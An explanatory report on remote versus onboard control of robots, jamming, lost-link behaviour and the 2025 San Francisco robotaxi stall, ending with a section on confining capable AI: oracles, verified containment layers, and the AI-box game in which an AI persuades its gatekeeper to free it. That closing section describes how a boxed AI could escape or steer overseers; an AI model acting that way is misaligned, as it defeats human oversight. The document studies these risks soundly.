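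A delay of this length still allowed fairly delicate work. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 tasks, and it did well at folding cloth and wrapping a wire around headphones. Two competing models struggled with those jobs even though they ran on a workstation and didn't have to send data to the cloud. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The tests also used pairs of arms fixed to a table, which don't need to balance.

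To get the short response time, Google DeepMind settled for a distilled backbone, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. A large reasoning model that thinks for ten seconds before answering can't guide a robot's hand from moment to moment, even when it runs in a data centre. It is more useful for planning, where a wait of several seconds does less harm.

Some newer designs add a separate layer for navigation. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a system from Alibaba's Qwen team in which a large planning model breaks a goal, such as finding a mug, into smaller steps and sends each one in ordinary language to a smaller navigation model. The navigation model uses camera images to output eight waypoints, each with a position and a heading. On a legged robot, another controller has to turn those waypoints into leg movements. The planner keeps a written record of the places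 the robot has searched, so it doesn't need to process every video frame.

The layers can be in the same place. In *Three-tier humanoid robot architecture shift opens edge AI opportunities*, Liao (2026), of the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, describes an industry converging on a "big brain, small brain" design, with computing moving from the cloud into the robot, and even into its hands and feet. A robot built this way could still have both brains if it lost its connection.

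Researchers disagree about how fast the upper layers need to run. *RoboECC* (2026), which proposes splitting a VLA between a robot and the cloud, sets the requirement at more than 30 actions a second and puts unoptimised VLAs at 3 to 5. Jiang and colleagues consider 10 inferences a second acceptable and 100 high-performance. These figures measure different things, since one inference can produce 50 actions. The Qwen navigation model runs about five times a second, which is fast enough for choosing waypoints but far too slow for balancing.

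### Remote and onboard computers compared

A remote server responds sooner than an onboard computer if it saves more time on inference than it loses to the network and the queue. Wang and colleagues measured inference times for π0.5 of 108 milliseconds on the Thor and 29 on the RTX 5090, a saving of 79 milliseconds. With the model's official software, which is slower on both machines, the saving was 127 milliseconds. For MiniCPM-Robot, another VLA, it was 33 milliseconds with the faster software. As software improves, the saving shrinks but the network delay stays the same, which will favour onboard computers unless the models grow as well.

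*RoboECC* describes existing robot computers as barely able to run VLAs in real time. This was a stronger argument for using the cloud when inference took several times as long. Seven months later, Xu and colleagues published tests of 18 VLAs and judged that onboard inference is becoming more feasible. Newer hardware and faster software support their view, at least for models of a few billion parameters.

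The Qwen team compared remote and onboard computing on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. With a navigation model of 4 billion parameters, latency, including network time, averaged 196 milliseconds on a remote server and 204 on an onboard Thor computer. The 8-millisecond difference hardly matters, but the remote server's response times varied more, with occasional spikes. The Qwen team considers the onboard computer more reliable for tasks such as following a moving person.

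The variation matters because a robot must receive each chunk of actions before the previous one runs out. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how often the actions arrive in time, since an average can hide the late ones. Even with an average of 196 milliseconds, a robot could occasionally wait a full second for its next actions while a person is in its path.

A server in the same building has a clearer advantage. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) timed four VLAs on a Thor and on two more powerful GPUs that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi 7, the latest generation. Even including the network, the servers' latency was as low as a third of the Thor's. The Thor was limited to 70 watts, a little over half its maximum, so the gap might be smaller at full power. But a battery-powered robot may well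 need such a limit, and offloading the computing would also save it energy.

Adamopoulos and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems also tested how many robots could share a server. With their scheduling software, a server with four GPUs handled requests from up to 64 robots using eight different models, and at least 98% of the replies met their deadlines. If each robot sent two requests a second, a 2% miss rate would mean an average of one late reply every 25 seconds per robot. An arm that packs boxes can pause briefly when a reply is late, but a robot that can't safely pause needs some other form of control in the meantime.

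These results don't carry over to a cloud service thousands of kilometres away. A factory owner can choose the radio equipment, limit the number of robots and keep the cables short. A robot on a public mobile network shares it with other users, and its requests may pass through many routers on the way to a data centre. The same GPU could therefore be the faster option in the factory but the slower one over the public network.

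*VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) tests a different split, in which a robot alternates between a large remote model and a tiny local one. The local model has about 7.4 million parameters, roughly 1/400 as many as the remote model, GR00T N1.7. It uses the current camera images, the robot's position and its recent actions to predict a complete chunk of new actions. This takes 21 milliseconds on a cheap robot computer, while GR00T takes 289 milliseconds on a workstation GPU, not counting network delay.

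On a physical arm, this cut calls to GR00T by 70% to 72% per successful attempt. The arm had to put a ball in a bowl or a glue stick in a cup, and Cao and colleagues saw no drop in success over 75 trials of each task. When they put the objects in places the training had not covered, the arm succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts with the ball and all 25 with the glue stick, the same as with GR00T alone. They ran the local model on a Mac during these trials and measured its speed on the robot computer separately.

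Cao and colleagues tested the effect of delay most directly in a simulation where obstacles moved while the remote model was computing. With a delay of three control steps, π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove and 50% of attempts to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Replacing half of its decisions with immediate ones from a local model raised those rates to 88.5% and 65.5%. In simulations without the added delay, similar substitutions slightly lowered success, so the improvement probably came from faster decisions rather than better ones. However, the local model needs training for its particular tasks, and Cao and colleagues warn that it is not a safety controller.

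### When a person is at the controls

Engineers studied the problem of delay long before they had AI models to run robots. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people to operate a simple mechanical hand that responded after a delay. People stopped trying to move it continuously and instead made a short move, waited to see the result and then made the next one.

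With this move-and-wait strategy, people can work accurately despite long delays, but each move adds another delay. With the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds, a job that takes 20 moves would take at least 52 seconds longer. The strategy also depends on the robot's surroundings staying still during the wait. Sheridan and Ferrell later proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and a computer at the far end carries them out.

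Robotaxi companies now use a version of this. When a driverless car is unsure how to proceed, it can ask a remote worker, who might tell it whether a road is closed. The car's software still does the steering and braking. Waymo (2026), which runs such a service in several US cities, had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any one time in February. It reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a round trip takes about 300 or 500 milliseconds. The worker probably needs several seconds to understand the scene, which means the network accounts for only a small part of the wait.

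Other companies gave their figures to the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, which published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility reported delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds each way, but 500 in the worst case. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the worker and 80 to get back, perhaps because video takes longer to send than a short instruction. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars need help.

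Waymo told Senator Markey's office that distance matters less than network infrastructure. The office replies that Waymo's own figures undermine this, and to some extent they do. The delay is 150 milliseconds when the workers are in the United States and 100 milliseconds longer when they are in the Philippines, about 11,000 km from California. Light takes roughly 55 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre, which accounts for a little over half of the extra delay. But most of the first 150 milliseconds must come from something other than distance.

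There is no agreed limit for a safe delay. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter to the companies that a latency of 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance, and in a later report that it can make driving dangerous. Both statements concern remote driving, in which a person steers the car, and the office acknowledges in the report that nobody has established a threshold for advice. Markey has announced plans for a bill that would set standards for latency and workers' locations.

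The distinction between advice and driving isn't completely firm. Tesla lets its workers take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour. Waymo said its staff had done this only in training.

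Advice can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to delay. The companies all told Markey's office that their cars would reject dangerous guidance, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Markey's report raises the possibility that the worker was looking at outdated images, but doesn't establish it. If the worker misread the scene, a faster connection would not have helped.

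Some home humanoids also rely on remote human operators. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learnt. Remote operation lets a company sell a robot before its AI can do every chore, and the sessions can provide training data. It also means a stranger may see inside the customer's home through the robot's cameras. A remotely operated humanoid still has to balance itself, because a human operator's commands also arrive late.

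Soviet drivers on Earth steered the Lunokhod rovers across the Moon in the early 1970s, even though the rovers had little autonomy. The rovers were slow, and their eight wheels let them stop without falling over. At 2 km per hour, a vehicle covers about 1.4 metres during the minimum round-trip signal delay between Earth and the Moon.

Driving slowly isn't enough to overcome the communication delay between Earth and Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover has a top speed of about 4 cm per second, yet it could travel between 15 and 110 metres before a driver on Earth saw a rock and the command to stop reached the rover. Moving a short distance and then waiting for the next command would be safe, but the rover would spend nearly all its time waiting. Mission staff therefore choose where the rover should go and send instructions in batches, often for a whole Martian day. As it drives, the rover photographs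 the ground ahead, and its onboard software maps the hazards and picks a path around them.

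## What happens when the radio link is jammed, lost or taken over?

A robot that loses its radio link does whatever its makers programmed it to do in that case. It may stop, hover, go home or carry on, and each of these is dangerous in some situations. An enemy's jammer can cause the loss, and so can a power cut. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis stood still at junctions because too few people were free to answer their requests for help. A takeover can be worse than a loss because the robot keeps working under someone else's control.

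### How jamming works

A jammer doesn't have to damage a robot's radio or crack its encryption. It only has to drown out the operator at the receiver. Engineers measure this with the jammer-to-signal ratio, or J/S. In free space, with nothing nearby to absorb or reflect the signals, the formula is

J/S = (jammer power × jammer gain) / (sender power × sender gain) × (sender distance / jammer distance)²

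Gain is how much an antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver, and both distances are measured to the receiver. The formula squares the distances because radio waves spread out as they travel, so a signal is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. If the ratio is above 1, the jamming signal is stronger than the intended one, and a simple radio will usually fail.

Suppose the operator and the jammer have identical transmitters and antennas, but the operator is 10 km from the robot and the jammer is 1 km away. The powers and gains cancel out, which leaves (10/1)² = 100, so the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the operator's at the robot's receiver. To match it, the operator would need 100 times the power or would have to come within 1 km of the robot. A jammer near the robot can therefore overpower a much more expensive transmitter farther away.

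Distance matters even more near the ground, where reflections partly cancel the signal. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a formula for low antennas in which signal strength falls with the fourth power of distance. By that formula, the jammer's signal in the example above would be 10,000 times as strong if all the antennas were at the same height. In one of Warrington's own examples, a radio is 4 km from a jammer with an effective power of 8 watts and 3 km from its partner, which has 5 watts. The jammer's signal arrives about twice as strong as the partner's, partly because the jammer's antenna is higher. The partner can "burn through" the jamming by moving to within 2.5 km of the radio, but if the jammer moves 1 km closer, the partner has to come within 1.9 km.

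Jamming affects receivers, so it can block one direction of a link and leave the other working. Warrington ranks this as the jammer's second-best outcome, after blocking both directions. Blocking one direction may work just as well against a remotely run robot, because the robot has to send images and receive actions in return. A jammer beside the robot blocks the actions, while one beside the base station blocks the images.

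### Getting a signal through

A spread-spectrum radio uses a much wider band of frequencies than its data needs. It may hop from one frequency to another or spread each bit across the whole band, following a pattern that the receiver also has. A jammer without the pattern has to spread its power over the whole band, and most of that power is wasted. The sender's advantage is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate.

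The less data a link carries, therefore, the harder it is to jam. In a band 10 megahertz wide, a video link at 2 megabits per second gets an advantage of 5, while a stop command at 10 bits per second gets an advantage of a million. If the jammer and the sender have equal transmitters and the sender is 10 km from the receiver, the jammer could overpower the video from about 4.5 km but would have to come within 10 metres to overpower the stop command. These figures assume ideal radios in free space. Real radios do worse, partly because a strong jammer can overload their electronics. Spreading also takes up scarce bandwidth that other people want to use.

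A directional antenna on the receiver also helps. The fuller formula in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power* includes the receiving antenna's gain towards the jammer and towards the sender. If the antenna picks up the sender ten times as well as the jammer, J/S falls to a tenth. But the antenna has to keep pointing at the sender as the robot turns and moves, and it's little use if the jammer is in the same direction.

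Fibre-optic cable carries the signal as light through glass, so there's no radio link to jam. The robot has to unreel the cable behind it, which adds weight and limits its range, and the cable can snag. The cable can also be expensive. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350.

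### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest body of evidence on jammed robots. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army research paper based on 38 interviews. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer using goggles that show the drone's camera feed. Most of these depend on radio, and both sides jam them.

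Estimates of how often the drones succeed vary widely. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of manually controlled drones at around 10% to 20%. *Engines of war*, a press article, cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets, so 20% to 40% reach them. Longterm Wiki, summarising a news report, gives a success rate of 30% to 50% under jamming, and as little as 10% for new pilots.

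These figures don't measure how much of the failure is due to jamming, because drones also fail when pilots miss, batteries run out or defenders shoot them down. The rates also vary with the pilot's skill and the part of the front, and a drone that reaches its target doesn't always hit it. Measuring the effect of jamming properly would require comparing similar drones and pilots with and without it, but armies at war have little reason to arrange such a comparison or publish the results.

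The closest thing to a comparison comes from CSIS, which says drones with autonomous navigation succeed around 70% to 80% of the time. An operator selects the target while the link is working, and software on the drone then tracks it in the camera images and steers towards it. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. CSIS also reports that one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine.

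There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. CSIS got its information from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems. The software makes up for poor piloting as well as jamming, so jamming can't explain the whole difference. CSIS also notes that the drones aren't very precise and that Ukrainian forces accept a hit within a "reasonable radius". The sample was also small in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

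Even so, the formula gives good reason to expect onboard guidance to help. Defenders often put jammers close to what they are protecting, so the jamming gets stronger as the drone approaches. If the transmitters are equally powerful and the operator is 10 km away, the jammer's signal at the drone is 100 times as strong as the operator's when the jammer is 1 km away, and 10,000 times as strong at 100 metres. CSIS reports that target recognition works from an average of 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. The drone can therefore do without its link where the link is most likely to fail, using only a small model on a cheap chip.

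Russia has tried fitting jammers to the rear of some of its long-range Shahed drones to disrupt the interceptor drones that chase them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. An interceptor that relied on a radio link to its pilot would face stronger jamming as it got closer. A US analyst called the early results mixed, and a senior Ukrainian official played down the jammers.

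Radio links have improved too. Molloy describes a move from analogue video to digital links that hop between frequencies. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jamming units need far more equipment to cover that range, and Molloy says they still leave gaps. Some drones carry SIM cards and use the mobile network, which avoids building a separate link but only works while the network is up.

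Both sides also use fibre-optic drones. Schwennesen writes in *Eyewitness to war* that they are no longer niche, especially where radio is jammed. In early 2026 Ukrainian military sources described Russian fibre-optic drones that lay on the ground near supply routes until a target came close, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. A cable suits this tactic because radio signals fade quickly at ground level. The Kyiv Independent says Ukraine relies on fibre much less than Russia does, so the rise in fibre prices has hurt Russia more.

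Controlling a drone by cable doesn't protect its operator. RUSI reports that units such as Russia's Rubicon Centre hunt for Ukrainian drone operators. If they kill the operator, the drone loses its pilot, however good its link is.

### What a robot does without its link

Engineers choose a robot's lost-link behaviour before they know where the robot will be when it loses contact, and each of the four common choices fails in some locations.

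| Behaviour | Where it works well | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A warehouse robot on a flat floor | A car on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance |
| Hover | A drone in clear air with plenty of charge | A drone with a nearly empty battery, or one near an airport |
| Return | A drone with a clear route and working navigation | A drone that has lost satellite navigation too, or has a building in its way |
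| Continue | A rover on a route that its own sensors can check | Any robot whose instructions are wrong or out of date |

In war, returning can also lead an enemy to the operator. Stopping isn't always simple either, because a humanoid has to keep balancing after everything else has stopped.

The engineers also have to decide how long the signal must be gone before the robot treats the link as lost. Wireless connections often drop for a moment, and a robot that stopped every time would get little done. But the longer it waits, the further it moves without guidance. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, a robot that waited two seconds would cover three metres before it reacted.

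A robot can do better by choosing a response to suit the situation, as a driver with a failing engine looks for a safe place to pull over. To do this, it has to work out where it is, what's around it and which option will do the least harm. A remotely run robot has to do so while cut off from its main computer. Handling a lost link safely may therefore require some of the onboard intelligence that remote control was meant to make unnecessary.

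### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and that evening many of Waymo's driverless taxis waited for remote workers who were slow to answer.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It blamed the stalled cars on a backlog caused by a spike in requests for confirmation.

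*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's representative cited trade secrets when refusing to tell a January hearing of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

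These numbers don't show how many stops the backlog caused. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and it leaves out how long each stop lasted. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Its figure of 63 manual retrievals does match the company's percentage.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation, and one delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

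Waymo's and SFMTA's accounts don't fully agree. Waymo told the commission it knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while SFMTA found at least four. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but the city got the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, when many cars were still on the streets. SFMTA thinks its count is too low because its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also admits it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

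It isn't clear that many cars lost their connection. The outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) presented it as a warning about robotaxis losing contact with remote staff. But if the company's explanation is right, the requests got through and there were too few people to answer them. The car is left waiting either way, though a better radio would help only if the connection failed.

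A shortage of remote workers is easy to miss when cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut can affect them all at once. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide. If it had the same number during the power cut and all of them had helped only San Francisco, there would have been one worker for about every twelve of the 829 cars. The stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

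Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune that Waymo's San Francisco outage was an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Backup staff would help with a backlog, but not if the mobile network went down.

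Waymo has mostly tried to make its cars ask for help less often. It told the commission that it can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and that it gets an alert when requests suddenly rise. This should help in the next power cut, but it also means the cars make more decisions without a human check. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker covers. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how well the company would cope with an earthquake.

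### When someone else gives the commands

Jamming stops commands from arriving. In a takeover, an attacker sends their own commands or changes the software that interprets them. Eavesdropping is a milder breach. Molloy reports that soldiers could watch the video from early analogue FPV drones by tuning a receiver to the right frequency, a weakness that digital links have largely removed.

Encryption and digital signatures help a robot reject commands from strangers. They don't help if the attacker has control of the server that signs the commands, because the robot then receives false commands with valid signatures. (They don't help against jamming either.)

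The number of robots at risk depends on what they share. An attacker who breaks into one robot's link reaches only that robot, but one who took over the shared server that Adamopoulos and colleagues tested could have reached up to 64. A company's software updates can go to every robot it has sold.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, divides a robot system into four layers, from the motors and sensors at the bottom to the cloud services at the top. These services connect a whole fleet to shared models, data and updates. The survey's main argument is that faults and attacks rarely stay in the layer where they begin, so a compromised cloud service can cause a robot to collide with something.

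Self-contained robots are safer in one respect, since they can keep working without a command server. But a thousand robots that run the same software also have the same flaws, and most will still need updates. If the robots have no network connection, an attacker may have to reach them one at a time, but engineers will also have to reach each robot to fix a flaw.

Feng and colleagues recommend checks during operation and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands whatever their source. A limit on speed or force, built into the motor controller where remote software can't change it, would restrict the damage from a stolen server. It wouldn't prevent all harm, because a slow, gentle robot can still unlock a door for a burglar.

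### Should a robot need its link?

If a robot can't work without its radio link, its owners can halt it by cutting the link, provided it is designed to stop when the link is lost. Enemy jamming or a power station failure can halt it too. A robot that can work without the link will keep going in all these cases, but its owners can't call it back until they regain contact. CSIS says that people in Ukraine still make the decision to attack and can override the drone's software. But jamming can block an override sent by radio like any other command, so if a civilian walks into view after the link has failed, the operator can't call off the strike.

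It makes sense for a robot to depend on the link where stopping does little harm and the network is good, as in a warehouse. A broken connection there interrupts work for a few minutes, and a stationary robot is unlikely to hurt anyone. Keeping the model in a data centre also protects it from theft. A robot that carries its model can be captured or stolen along with its software, which is one reason Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, according to CSIS.

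The case for independence is strongest where the link is least reliable or where stopping is dangerous. A rescue robot in a collapsed building may have no signal. In a city, independence also protects against hundreds of machines needing help at once during an emergency.

Engineers can keep some control over a self-contained robot by giving it a narrow radio channel used only to recall it. The robot doesn't have to send video to anyone to act, so the channel needs to carry only a few bits. As the spread-spectrum calculation showed, such a signal can survive jamming that would cut off a remotely run robot. The signal needs a digital signature, or anyone could recall the robot. It won't reach a robot that is deep underground or out of range.

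The makers therefore still have to decide how long the robot may keep operating without contact with its owners. This limit sets both the longest outage the robot can work through and the longest time it can be beyond recall. A ten-minute limit would let a walking robot work through most dropped connections, but the robot could end up 900 metres from where its owners last had contact with it.

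## How well does confinement hold, and what does it cost?

There is little direct evidence on how well a sealed machine would hold a highly capable AI. The AI agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 ran on networked hardware, and the best-known attempts to talk a guard into releasing an AI were role-plays between people. The arguments suggest that sealing an AI removes many of the ways it could do harm, but that it can't protect people who choose to act on the AI's answers and also removes much of what customers pay for.

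### The case for sealing an AI

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design successors more intelligent than themselves, which then do the same. Chalmers proposed that developers first build such systems in a simulated world with no way out, and watch how they behave in many situations before deciding whether to give them access to the real world.

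Chalmers thought confining an AI to a virtual world was almost certainly safer than giving it a body, though not foolproof. An AI with a body shares people's surroundings, so it may compete with them for space and energy, and it can injure them.

Chalmers also explained that the ideal is out of reach because an AI is useless unless somebody observes it, and whatever they observe can influence them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, could work out what to show its observers so that they would let it out. Developers would therefore also have to stop information from getting in, by not talking to the AI, not letting it read human writing, and avoiding clues that anyone had designed its world. Chalmers expected a superintelligence to escape regardless, but he thought these precautions might contain earlier, weaker systems long enough for developers to study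 them.

Developers have already broken the rule about human writing by training language models on enormous amounts of it. A sealed room can still limit what such a model sends out, but it can't remove what the model has already learned about people.

A less isolated design is the Oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One precaution they discuss is resetting it after every question. An oracle with no memory of earlier conversations can't easily carry out a plan across many of them, and its users can ask the same question in different words and compare the answers. Today's language models are easy to reset because their parameters normally stay fixed after training, so each conversation starts from the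 same point unless the operator adds a memory.

Nick Bostrom suggested tighter limits in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Developers could restrict an oracle to answering yes or no, a single bit of information. They could also build several oracles with slightly different code and knowledge, and show people an answer only if all of them agreed. Bostrom recommended controls like these only as a supplement to alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that match what people want.

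In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if superintelligence were known to be only ten years away, he would have developers build an oracle with no internet access and restricted answers instead of a general-purpose agent. He warned that even an oracle would have a reason to escape, because escaping could give it more computing power and perhaps control over which questions people asked it.

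A sealed room would reduce the risk of harm even if it sometimes failed. Suppose that one new model in ten would do serious harm given the chance, and that a sealed room stops nine attempts in ten. Only one model in a hundred would then cause serious harm. These figures are invented, and the room's success rate would probably fall as models became more capable.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a way to verify the containment layer, the software that every action has to pass through to reach the outside, without trusting the AI. Most safety methods, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or monitoring its reasoning, depend on how the model has learnt to behave. This method uses Dafny, a programming language designed for mathematical proofs about programs, and makes no assumptions about what the AI will output. If the proof succeeds, the layer blocks every forbidden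 action.

The proof doesn't make the AI itself safe, and it covers only rules that somebody can write as code. A rule like "send nothing over the network" is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that blocks all harmful advice and still lets useful advice through.

### Useful answers affect the world

That difficulty is central to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless, because people can benefit from an AI only by acting on its answers, which gives it influence. The companion imagines an AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice, who is supposed to build some miraculous technology with its help. Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can in effect use her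 arms and legs.

This can work even if Alice isn't gullible. She follows the instructions because she wants the technology, and she can't tell which steps are harmful.

How much safety people lose by using a confined AI depends on how much information its answers carry and how easily people can check them, so the companion's conclusion that they lose the safety of confinement as soon as they use the AI is too strong. An oracle that answered one yes-or-no question a day would send out 365 bits a year, about as much as 50 characters of text, which is too little to hold the blueprint for an unfamiliar machine. But even a one-word answer can do damage, since a false yes to the question of whether a new drug is safe could kill a lot of people.

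Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an oracle splits a huge number into two factors, anyone can multiply them to see whether it's right. A small program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however strange the proof looks. But the designer of a chip with billions of transistors could hide a flaw that no reviewer would ever find. The companion compares checking a superintelligence's inventions to understanding a machine built by aliens who have a powerful incentive to trick you.

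Clinical trials can only partly check a drug that an oracle proposes. They can measure what the drug does even if nobody knows why it works, but they catch only the harm that appears during the trial. An oracle is therefore best suited to narrow questions with checkable answers. Some of these are very valuable, but they don't cover most of what people hope to get from a superintelligence.

A correct answer can also do harm if the wrong person reads it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study this problem with game theory. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the table of payoffs, A. If the defender chooses between her moves with probabilities p and the attacker with probabilities q, her expected payoff is

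pᵀAq

The defender wants the p that maximizes her payoff against the strongest possible attack, while the attacker wants the q that minimizes her payoff against her best defense. Finding these strategies may take more computation than either can manage, so an AI helps by publishing advice.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that if an AI's public advice always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy, an attacker who is at least as good at computing as she is can always find his. This is because in nearly all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can get the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is, as far as anyone knows, an easier kind of problem than solving the game from scratch.

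They also give an example about information. A treasure is in one of two places, and each player picks one place to search. If both find it, they split it, and if neither does, each still counts as getting half. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets three-quarters on average. If it tells both, they split the treasure and she is back to half.

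This result favours a sealed machine in one respect. The proof depends on the advice being public, and Mattsson and colleagues point out that private advice to the defender avoids the conflict. A chatbot on the internet usually can't tell who is asking, but the owners of a sealed machine can choose who reads its answers and keep them secret. In some games, revealing only part of the information also helps the defender without helping the attacker, which is a reason to limit the machine's output. Neither measure helps if the chosen readers intend harm.

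### Can an AI talk its way out?

The writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Each minute for the masters would give the prisoner the equivalent of nearly two years to think of advice that would help the masters but also set the prisoner free. An operator can take away much of that advantage by running the AI only while it answers a question and limiting how much computing it may use, but these limits also make it worse at hard questions.

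Yudkowsky tried to test the persuasion argument in 2002 with a game called the AI-box experiment. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. Yudkowsky's rules forbid real bribes and threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal what happened without the other's consent.

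Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He offered Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. He later played three more games with people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

That makes three wins in five games. The five gatekeepers weren't a random sample of people, since they had volunteered and Yudkowsky chose whom to play. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

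Reports from other players are just as mixed. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the pseudonymous player Tuxedage reports two wins and describes games in both roles. A gatekeeper admits defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player made no progress against a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting, and a commenter claims never to have lost as gatekeeper. Another commenter planned to give the same refusal to every offer and put up with two boring hours. People who win have more reason to write about the game than people who were bored, so counting these reports wouldn't give a reliable success rate.

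Yudkowsky keeps the conversations secret so that sceptics can't read them and decide they would never have been persuaded. The secrecy also prevents others from judging whether the winning arguments would work on a real guard or only on someone playing a game.

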